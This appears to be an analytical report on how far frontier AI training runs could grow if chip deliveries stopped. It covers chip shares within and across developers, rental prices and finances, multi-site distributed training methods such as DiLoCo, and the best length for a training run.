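| Run's share of OpenAI's chips | 20–50% | 7–11% |
| H100e running worldwide | about 3 million | 20–26 million |
| Run's share of the world's chips | 1–3% | about 1% |

OpenAI would earlier have found it very hard to fit in a run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had begun the year with about 500,000. Using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", he says, because the company also needed chips for its users and experiments. By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100e was only about 11% of OpenAI's total.

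Despite OpenAI's new chips, its next flagship model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then improves its behaviour and its ability to solve problems. Most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new post-training methods that teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that, with these methods, a model could match its previous performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that would once have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could do as well with $20 million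 of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it chose a smaller one because post-training needs many experiments and carefully made data, and because competitors were pressuring it to release something soon.

The industry's largest training run did not shrink with GPT-5, because Grok 4 had come out a few weeks earlier and probably took more compute to train than GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 helps explain why the largest runs have not kept pace with the number of chips. Developers found cheaper ways to improve their models while their fleets kept growing. If the fleet triples and the largest run stays the same size, headroom triples. With runs growing fivefold a year, that adds about eight months to how long existing chips could support larger runs.

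Not all of this headroom is easy to use. OpenAI's chips were in use in 2025, when the company was projected to spend $9 billion on research compute, up from $5 billion. Epoch AI warns that a shortage of good training data or reinforcement learning tasks could keep developers from enlarging runs even when they have enough chips. Its best guess was that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, and GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction.

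### Whether runs are still growing fivefold a year

The evidence for fivefold growth is good up to early 2025 and thin after that. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the trend at 4.6-fold a year, using a database of publicly known models. The first model in the database above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. The database adds models some time after their training and omits any that companies never reveal.

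Developers also disclose less about training compute than they used to. For several large models, Epoch AI had to infer the amount from benchmark scores. These estimates are a weak test of the trend because a better training method can raise a model's score without more compute.

The trend describes the largest runs, which do not always produce the best models. According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), Anthropic said the model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in 2024, but the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. That run was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta never released, according to Epoch AI.

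OpenAI's two largest known runs also suggest slower growth. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's cluster and training time imply that it used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (plausible range 0.9–4.2 × 10²⁶). The middle of the range for GPT-6 Astra is about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five or six times as much. OpenAI trained the two models roughly two years apart, so its largest runs grew by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Fivefold annual growth would have made the second run 25 times as large as the first, slightly more than the highest ratio these ranges allow.

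Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would put the industry's largest training run at about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. GPT-6 Astra probably fell short of that, and there is no public evidence of a larger run. Fivefold growth is therefore better treated as a past pace that developers might return to than as a measured rate for 2026.

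## How far one run's share could rise

A developer can raise one run's share of the fleet by giving the run more of the chips the developer already has, which takes only a decision by its managers. It can also get chips that other companies are using, but then someone else has to give up capacity and the developer has to pay for it.

### Moving chips within one developer

OpenAI could have about 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's training run used roughly 250,000. A run on all of OpenAI's chips would therefore use about 28 times as many. This is the upper bound for this first step, and OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT and stop all its experiments for months to reach it. If OpenAI's capacity only tripled in 2026, to 5.2 million H100e, the upper bound would be about 21 times.

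Research chips are the easiest to move to a single training run, since customers would not notice. If OpenAI still divides its compute about equally between research and serving users, as it did in 2025, it has about 3.5 million H100e for research.

| Chips given to one run | H100e | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of OpenAI's chips | 1.4 million | 5.6 |
| All research chips | 3.5 million | 14 |
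| All chips | 7 million | 28 |

The first row has a precedent, because GPT-4.5 used 20–50% of OpenAI's chips in 2024. The second is harder to justify, but a run could reach most of that share without stopping other research. Suppose OpenAI put 2.5 million H100e on a run for a hundred days, ten times as many as GPT-6 Astra used. The run would take about 70% of the research chips while it lasted, or a fifth of the year's research compute. The remaining million H100e would still be more than OpenAI had for all its research at the end of 2025. Researchers could also do many of their experiments before the run, while settling its design. But work on other models would have to wait, and developers usually have several in progress.

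Moving chips from serving users to training costs revenue. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If OpenAI closed its services for a hundred days, it would lose about $11 billion, and many customers would not come back. In return, the largest possible run would double in size, which is equal to five months of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

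The loss from each chip moved from serving customers to training differs between companies. OpenAI told its shareholders that its first-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion and its cost of revenue, mainly inference, was $3.5 billion, as relayed in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). That is about $1.60 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving customers. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). These averages overstate the loss from the first chips moved, because a developer would start with the chips serving the users who pay least.

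Anthropic also has fewer chips serving customers that it could move to training. Kahn reports that it spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research in the same six months. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's entire compute bill in the second quarter was $5.6 billion, so the $9.7 billion may cover both research and serving. Either way, research took at least three-quarters of the spending. Anthropic could therefore give most of its chips to one run without turning customers away.

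These costs would change in a crash that began with weak demand. Anthropic's customers can often reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice, but the company owes much of its compute bill whether or not it uses the chips. If customers left, some serving chips would be idle, and moving them to a training run would cost almost nothing extra, though Anthropic would still have to find the money for the bill.

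### Why a freeze changes how developers gain share

The second step depends on chips that the five leading developers do not yet use. These were probably more than half of the chips running at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's example, the top two developers double their share from 20% to 40% in two and a half years by growing fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold a year.

The top developers' share of chips can rise without anyone losing chips. If the top two use 20 of the world's 100 chips, and a year later have 80 of 300, their share has risen from 20% to 27%. Everyone else's total has also risen, from 80 to 220. The top two gained share by getting 60 of the 200 new chips.

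After a delivery stop, the top two can gain share only by outbidding the companies that use the existing chips. To double their share, they would have to take a quarter of everyone else's chips. If spending stayed flat instead, they could also gain share by buying new chips. About 80 would arrive in the first year for every 100 already in use, and if the top two got half of them, their share would rise to a third. In an order stop, the last deliveries would go to whoever had ordered them.

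Some current users of the chips would be hard to outbid. Epoch AI's list of current users includes smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, researchers in fields such as biology, and the recommender systems of Meta and Google. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in the time people spend on Facebook and a 30% rise for videos on Instagram. Epoch AI thinks such improvements could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to Meta, so the company would want a high price for those chips.

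If OpenAI has 17% of the running fleet, getting all the rest would multiply its chips by six. The first step, within the company, could provide a larger increase, by a factor of 28.

### The Colossus 1 rental

The clearest example of existing capacity changing hands came in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the site had over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. Its capacity was roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025 and about half of xAI's.

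*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told the US Securities and Exchange Commission about their deal. By June, the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, or $5.30 per GPU-hour. That is about $3 per H100e-hour if the GPUs at Colossus 2 were Blackwells. Live in the Future quotes figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put the average rent for an H100 at $2.35 an hour in March.

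The deal did not raise the combined share of the five leading developers, because xAI was one of them. SpaceX could spare the site partly because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, as it said in a prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic used the capacity to raise usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, rather than putting it straight into a bigger training run.

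The companies expanded the agreement several times. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. At June's price per H100e, that monthly payment would rent about 1.4 million H100e, or 3% of the fleet projected to be running at the end of the year. Some of those chips are probably new, so the deal only partly shifts existing chips between companies. OpenAI would need about five deals of that size to double its share of the fleet.

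There may not be many sellers like SpaceX. In an amended filing in November, Anthropic listed $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments as one of two main causes of its third-quarter operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. In the same quarter, SpaceX received about $5.0 billion from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute therefore seems to have come from SpaceX.

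A developer can also lose rented chips quickly. Either company can give 90 days' notice on one of the agreements from January 2027 and on the other from March. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* at the end of November that Anthropic was already returning chips to SpaceX.

### Contracts and owners

Most other capacity is harder to get because customers have reserved it for years to come. By 10 November, Anthropic alone had commitments of $900.9 billion, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be ended early, for example because a supplier still needs financing. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that only $4.3 billion of that amount falls before October 2027. OpenAI had promised its cloud suppliers an estimated $665 billion through 2030.

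During a freeze, contracts like these would protect a developer that could keep paying, because a richer rival could not get the same chips by offering the cloud company more. The developer also could not take chips that other customers had reserved unless they agreed to sublet them, as some probably would. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said AI startups were quietly trying to pass their servers on to others.

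Ownership of AI compute is concentrated enough that a developer would need to deal with only a few companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, and Meta owned about a tenth. But the big cloud companies also compete with their customers. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". All three have also invested in Anthropic, which gives them a reason to keep it supplied.

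Google could roughly double Google DeepMind's total compute, without renting any, by giving it the rest of the company's chips. But Google expected just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, and cloud customers have contracts too. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

### What chips cost to rent

Chip rents rose for most of 2026 and then began to fall. H100 rents in March were 40% higher than in October 2025. In November, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips dropped by 30–40% within weeks, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社 relaying The Information. The report attributes the drop to new US export controls, which left more chips available in the United States, and to expensive financing and construction bottlenecks, which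 had reduced AI companies' demand.

The fall also affected SpaceX. In June it had told regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". In November it cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips by a fifth or more.

The table converts reported prices to prices per H100e, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e. The long-contract price comes from 22V Research (2026) and is for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Its conversion uses the GB200's 1,210 H100e per megawatt, so the true price per H100e for Rubin should be lower.

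| Rental | Reported price | Per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Recent long contracts | $16 million per megawatt a year | $1.50 or less |
| H100, market average, March 2026 | $2.35 per GPU-hour | $2.35 |
| Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, June | $1.25 billion a month | about $3 |
| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters, before the cut | about $15 per GPU-hour | $6 |
| The same clusters, after the cut | $10–12 per GPU-hour | $4–5 |

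Cheaper small clusters may not help with a large run. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. As a seller, he has an interest in saying so, but it would not be surprising if the two prices diverged, since few sites have hundreds of thousands of connected chips.

Rents could fall much further in a deep slump. An owner with idle chips gains by accepting any rent above the cost of running them. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 would cost about 12 cents an hour. Cooling and staff would add to that, but the total would still be far below $2.35.

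That assumes weak demand caused the freeze. If a war or blockade had stopped deliveries while customers still wanted AI, existing chips would have become scarcer and rents would have risen. The strongest developers could have afforded some of that increase. Anthropic earned a little over two dollars in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, so it could have paid twice the price before its compute bill exceeded its revenue. Many smaller users would have stopped renting chips after a smaller increase.

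### Whether developers could pay

Renting 250,000 H100e for a hundred days costs $0.9–1.8 billion at $1.50 to $3.00 per H100e-hour. If runs grow fivefold a year by using more chips at the same rent, their cost also grows fivefold a year.

| Years of fivefold growth | H100e on the run | Rent for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | $0.9–1.8 billion |
| 1 | 1.25 million | $4.5–9 billion |
| 2 | 6.25 million | $22–45 billion |
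| 3 | 31 million | $110–225 billion |

After two years, a single run would cost about as much as OpenAI's 2026 revenue of $35 billion. Lower rents would make little difference. If rents fell 40%, the same budget would rent 1.7 times as many chips, which is less than four months of growth at that pace. A developer would pay less than the table shows if it moved chips it was already renting from other work to the run, which is another reason the first step is easier than the second.

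OpenAI would struggle to rent more chips in a crash. Dina reports that the company expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It used $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. If it has raised nothing since and spends as expected, it will have about $32 billion at the end of the year, enough for roughly ten months at the rate it expects for 2027.

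That projection assumes revenue triples to about $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $35 billion and costs did not change, the cash would run out in less than four months. OpenAI would cut its costs long before then, but it could not easily cut what it owes to cloud companies. It was already having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round in early December, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised the compute target it gave investors by more than 40% between February and July.

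Anthropic could survive longer without investors. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies submit before selling shares to the public. The amended version showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The share sale in November brought in more than $100 billion. Anthropic's operations also had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

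Anthropic's obligations for the year from October 2026 are $70.7 billion. Revenue at the third quarter's pace would almost cover that. With no revenue, the roughly $247 billion from its reserves and the share sale would cover about three and a half years at that rate. But the payments increase, and they total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic could therefore afford to rent more chips in the first year or two of a crash, but that would use money it needs for chips it has already promised to rent.

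In a crash, companies that own their chips would find it much easier to enlarge a run than companies that rent them. Google and Meta own most of their chips and also have profits from advertising. If they stopped buying new chips, they could spend the money they saved on running the old ones. Electricity for a hundred-day run on 2.5 million H100e would cost only about $700 million at the price assumed above, while renting the chips would cost $9–18 billion. If a renter went bankrupt, the chips it had rented would return to the cloud companies, which could use them or rent them to a stronger developer.

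### Separate national pools

No developer could bid for all of the world's chips. If running chips are divided among countries in the same proportions as past sales, about 30 million of the 42 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 will be in the United States, about 4 million in China, and about 8 million elsewhere.

US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Parekh describes new restrictions on their remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. He expects these restrictions to free up capacity for American developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term. All of China's chips together would be 17 times as many as GPT-6 Astra used, but OpenAI alone may have more.

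### If a government pooled the chips

A government could go further than any company by ordering owners and customers to give up their chips for a national training run. In the United States, the limit would be about 30 million H100e, or 120 times as many as GPT-6 Astra used. Taking them all would shut down the country's AI services and the recommender systems behind much online advertising.

Taking half would be less extreme and would give the run 15 million H100e, 60 times GPT-6 Astra's number, if engineers could get chips from different manufacturers to work together across many sites. Compensating owners and customers at $1.50 to $3.00 per H100e-hour would cost $54 billion to $108 billion for a hundred days, and businesses that lost their AI services would probably want more.

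Despite that disruption, the government would gain fairly little time. OpenAI could already reach 14 times GPT-6 Astra's chips by using all of its research compute. Going from 14 to 60 times would support less than a year of more growth at the fivefold pace.

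## Limits on using more sites, mixed chips and longer runs

OpenAI could give one run ten times as many chips as GPT-6 Astra used and still have some left for other research. But those 2.5 million H100e are spread across many buildings in several states and are not all the same kind of chip. They can train one model together only if they exchange results fast enough. A developer can also enlarge a run by training for longer, which puts less strain on the network but has its own limits.

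### Why the chips in a run have to communicate

A model is a set of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions, and update the parameters. The next step starts from the updated model, so no chip can get far ahead of the others. Developers divide this work among chips in three main ways.

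In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Once per step, the groups exchange their proposed changes to the model, called gradients, and all make the same update. A step in a very large run can take several seconds, so the groups communicate infrequently, which makes this method the best suited to long distances.

In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the group with the next layers. This needs more frequent communication, but slow links are less of a problem for large models than for small ones. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data the groups send but quadruples the arithmetic they do, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

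Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic within a single layer among chips. Many times in every step, the chips must combine their partial results before starting the next layer. Even short delays would leave them idle most of the time, so developers use this method only among chips with very fast connections, usually in the same rack.

Large runs combine all three methods, using tensor parallelism between neighbouring chips and data parallelism between buildings. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings.

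### The largest single sites

Keeping a run on one site is the simplest way to avoid slow links. Epoch AI's *Data centers* treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre. The table shows the five with the most computing capacity in November 2026.

| Site | Users | Chipmaker | H100e | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia | 1,112,000 | 4.4 |
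| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | Nvidia | 1,019,000 | 4.1 |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | Amazon | 818,000 | 3.3 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | Nvidia | 769,000 | 3.1 |
| Google Pryor (North) | Google DeepMind | Google | 637,000 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 has 2.6% of the 42 million H100e projected to be running at the end of the year. A run on all of its chips would be 4.4 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, an increase that takes 11 months at fivefold annual growth. Even a run of that size may not be possible, because three companies share the site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* warns that a whole data centre is not necessarily used for a single run, and the buildings on a site may not be networked together.

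The record for capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. When Epoch AI tested the effect of possible errors in its data, the rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that the site itself will still grow, reaching 1.8 million H100e early that year. Two sites of about 3.5 million H100e or more should follow around the end of 2027. If orders stopped at the end of 2026, Colossus 2 would probably still expand, but developers would have to fill the two larger sites mostly with existing chips.

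A run on 2.5 million H100e would therefore need several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that, on current trends, the largest run two years later could use about that many. The five largest operating sites where Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user have 2.6 million H100e in total, and OpenAI shares three of them with Microsoft. OpenAI also has chips at sites that Epoch AI has not identified, but these are probably smaller, and using them would add more links to the network.

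### Connecting distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses the term "distributed training" for a run across distant sites that one organisation coordinates. The most detailed public plan for such a run is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), which examines a hypothetical 10 GW project. No single location in the United States could easily supply that much electricity, but Epoch AI found 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern half of the country with 300 to 800 MW each to spare. Its plan places a new data centre near each plant and connects the centres with a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre.

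The data centres would hold about 9 million H100e, 37 times as many as GPT-6 Astra used. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI assumed that all of this compute would go to pre-training, the hardest part of training to spread across sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and learn from 2,000 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

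With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training would take about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. Epoch AI wanted communication to add no more than 5% to the training time, so the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange their gradients after each step.

Distance takes up little of that time, since a signal travels 4,800 km through fibre in only 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total more than a petabit (10¹⁵ bits). Each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

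Such a network would still be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch AI estimates it would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and its installation and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the server racks $150 billion.

Epoch AI concluded that the run was technically feasible. The 5% delay is a worst case, because chips can send some gradients while still calculating others. But the plan assumes that engineers can already coordinate hundreds of thousands of chips within each site, and that all the sites have the same new servers. A distributed run also has more links that can fail, needs more complicated software and requires permits to lay fibre across many states. Epoch AI therefore expected companies to prefer large single campuses where they could get enough power.

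That preference would matter less during a freeze, because developers would already have the sites and chips and only need to connect them. Under the same assumptions, a run on 2.5 million H100e would need links of about 2 petabits a second, a third of the speed in Epoch AI's plan. Microsoft already intends to connect its large AI data centres for distributed training. Nvidia has tested this on a smaller scale by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

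A developer without such a network might need to start building it before a freeze. Existing chips may support larger training runs for only two or three years after spending stops, and getting permits and laying fibre could take up much of that time.

### The limit on batch size

The feasibility of the 10 GW run depends heavily on its batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but beyond the critical batch size, more tokens hardly improve the estimate. Past that size, a developer that adds chips has to give each one a smaller part of the batch. The chips finish their calculations sooner but still have to exchange just as many gradients, so they spend a larger share of their time communicating.

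Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research in which the critical batch size grew with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. If that were still the limit, the 10 GW run would need 17 times as many steps, each taking only 0.27 seconds. The signal's trip around the ring would then add 9% to the training time, even if the links had unlimited capacity.

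If the square-root rule holds, network speed has to increase with the size of the run, but more slowly. Suppose a developer makes a run five times as large by multiplying both parameters and tokens by 2.2. The critical batch size rises by a factor of 1.5, so the run needs 1.5 times as many steps. To finish in the same number of days, the sites have to send 2.2 times as much data per step in two-thirds of the time, which requires links about 3.3 times as fast. Training for twice as long would halve the speed required.

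### Training with less communication

Developers that can't get such fast links can make the sites communicate less often. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews the main methods, many of which build on DiLoCo, introduced in 2023. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then combine their changes into one update and continue from the same model. Communicating every 500 steps instead of every step makes the model only slightly worse.

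The copies' parameters diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient, and this loss of efficiency grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI cites results in which using eight copies instead of one had the same effect as reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. If training compute grew fivefold each year, that would shorten the cushion by three months. If the pattern continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as one copy to reach the same performance. *SPICE* (2026) describes reducing this loss by having each copy exchange fewer parameters with a larger number of other copies.

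More recent results suggest the loss with eight copies could be smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a version that Google developed to keep chips from waiting for one another. Each group of chips trains continuously and sends parts of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and returns an update. If one group slows down or fails, the others continue. With eight groups, the method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and its models did about as well on standard tests as conventionally trained ones.

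The largest of these models had 9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The paper's reliability tests simulated millions of chips, but its real experiments used only thousands. Average test scores can also fail to reflect small differences in training efficiency. The researchers found that the method performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew, which is encouraging for frontier runs, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

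Public training runs over the internet also use far less compute than frontier runs. The largest that Epoch AI knew of at the end of 2025, including the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and the 40-billion-parameter Consilience, had used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, still only about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146.

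Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, and differences in training data make the comparison rough, but the compression clearly did not ruin the model. The run was small mainly because it had few chips. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), about 20 participants had eight Nvidia B200s each, or roughly 400 H100e in total.

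Epoch AI thinks that internet bandwidth will not limit such projects soon, but that their organisers will struggle to get enough chips. Large developers have the chips, but have had little reason to use these methods because they could build more efficient data centres instead. A spending freeze would limit that option, giving them more reason to use these methods.

Low-communication methods could also use chips that are free for only part of the day. Douillard and Rush's team simulated this with a small model by adding chips at intervals. When the added chips doubled the total, their method finished in 25% less time, while ordinary data parallelism gained nothing because moving the model to the new chips and coordinating them took too long. A developer might be able to train on its serving chips at night, when fewer customers need them.

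### Mixing different chips

Mixing old and new chips can slow a training run. Suppose a developer has 100 of Nvidia's GB200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and adds 100 H100s to the run. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the GB200s finish early and wait. All 200 chips then effectively work at the speed of an H100, and together they do less than the 100 GB200s could do alone.

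The developer can avoid this by giving faster chips more work. In Epoch AI's 10 GW plan, each data centre processes a part of the batch in proportion to its capacity. The Google researchers tried another solution with two generations of TPU. The slowest group of chips was 18% slower than the fastest, and all groups had additional random delays. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the others and 100% when none did, but without waiting the model became noticeably worse because most updates came from only one group. A short pause to collect updates from more groups restored the quality without leaving chips idle.

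This is good evidence that a developer can combine chip generations from the same maker, though an 18% difference is small compared with the gap between an H100 and a GB200. The test also used a small model, with 2 billion parameters.

Chips from different makers are harder to combine. The five largest sites use chips from three companies, and Anthropic alone uses all three. Each kind of chip has its own programming tools, so engineers have to write and optimise much of the training software separately. They also have to make sure small differences in how the chips round numbers do not disrupt training.

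Even switching a whole run to another maker's chips can cause delays. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Google's and Amazon's chips have better support, since leading developers already use them, but combining them in one run would still take a lot of engineering. A simpler solution is to pre-train the model on one maker's chips and use the others for work that needs less coordination.

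### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning involves a lot of such work, because the model must attempt many practice problems before the training chips can update it. Generating these attempts is inference, and a group of chips can do it without contacting the other groups until it finishes.

The generating chips don't need the latest version of the model, so developers often let them keep working with one that is two to five updates old while a new version is on its way. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte in 8-bit form, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second could deliver in 80 seconds. The links in the 10 GW plan are 60,000 times faster than that. The attempts the chips send back are mostly text and take up far less space than the model.

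Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, used this approach for INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 groups of chips generated attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters, and they used four times as much compute as the chips that updated it. If a reinforcement learning run on 2.5 million H100e had the same ratio, the 2 million generating attempts could be spread over almost any number of sites. The 500,000 updating the model would fit in half of Stargate Abilene.

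The benefit depends on how much of a frontier run is reinforcement learning, which developers rarely disclose. Epoch AI expected that much of the compute in a 10 GW project would go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data. The rest would still need fast links or low-communication methods.

The technical losses from using several sites therefore seem moderate. With a dedicated network, a 5% delay would shorten the cushion by less than two weeks, while the less favourable DiLoCo results suggest a loss of three months. Access to chips may be a tighter limit. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI assumed that one company could get only 10–40% of existing chips for a distributed run. That would be 4 to 17 million H100e in the fleet projected for the end of 2026, or 17 to 67 times as many as GPT-6 Astra used.

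### How long runs last, and why there is a limit

Training time for frontier language models has grown 1.4-fold a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models released since 2020 that were among the five largest when they came out. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3 each took around 100 days. A much smaller open run had a similar schedule. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced it on 2 September, with pre-training due to finish on 1 December.

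A developer could in theory train for several years, but a competitor that started later with better chips and software might overtake it. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to calculate the best length for a run.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and has to finish at time T. It can choose the starting time, S. Waiting lets it buy better chips, so the amount of training it can do per year grows exponentially with S, at a rate g. The total amount of training by the deadline is

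F = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the amount it could do per year if it started at time zero. To find the best starting time, take the derivative with respect to S and set it to zero:

H₀ × e^(gS) × (g(T − S) − 1) = 0

The best run length is T − S = 1/g, or one divided by the rate of progress. A developer planning a longer run would gain more from better chips by starting later than it would lose in training time, while one planning a shorter run would do better to start earlier.

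The rate g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.28 for chip performance per dollar, which would make the best run length 3.6 years. Better software and growing budgets also give developers reasons to wait. With all three included, the best length in their 2022 estimates was 6.5 months.

Growing budgets are a weaker reason to wait if the developer can add new chips to a run that has already started. For this reason, Epoch AI left budgets out when it updated the calculation. It assumed that software improves threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, which gives

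1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years

or 8.6 months, which Epoch AI rounds to nine. The 90% interval is 6 to 14 months. If runs keep getting longer at the same pace, they will reach this length around May 2027.

### How a freeze changes the best length

Once chip deliveries stop, a developer has no reason to wait for better chips or a larger chip budget. Only software still improves, so the best length for a training run becomes 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months.

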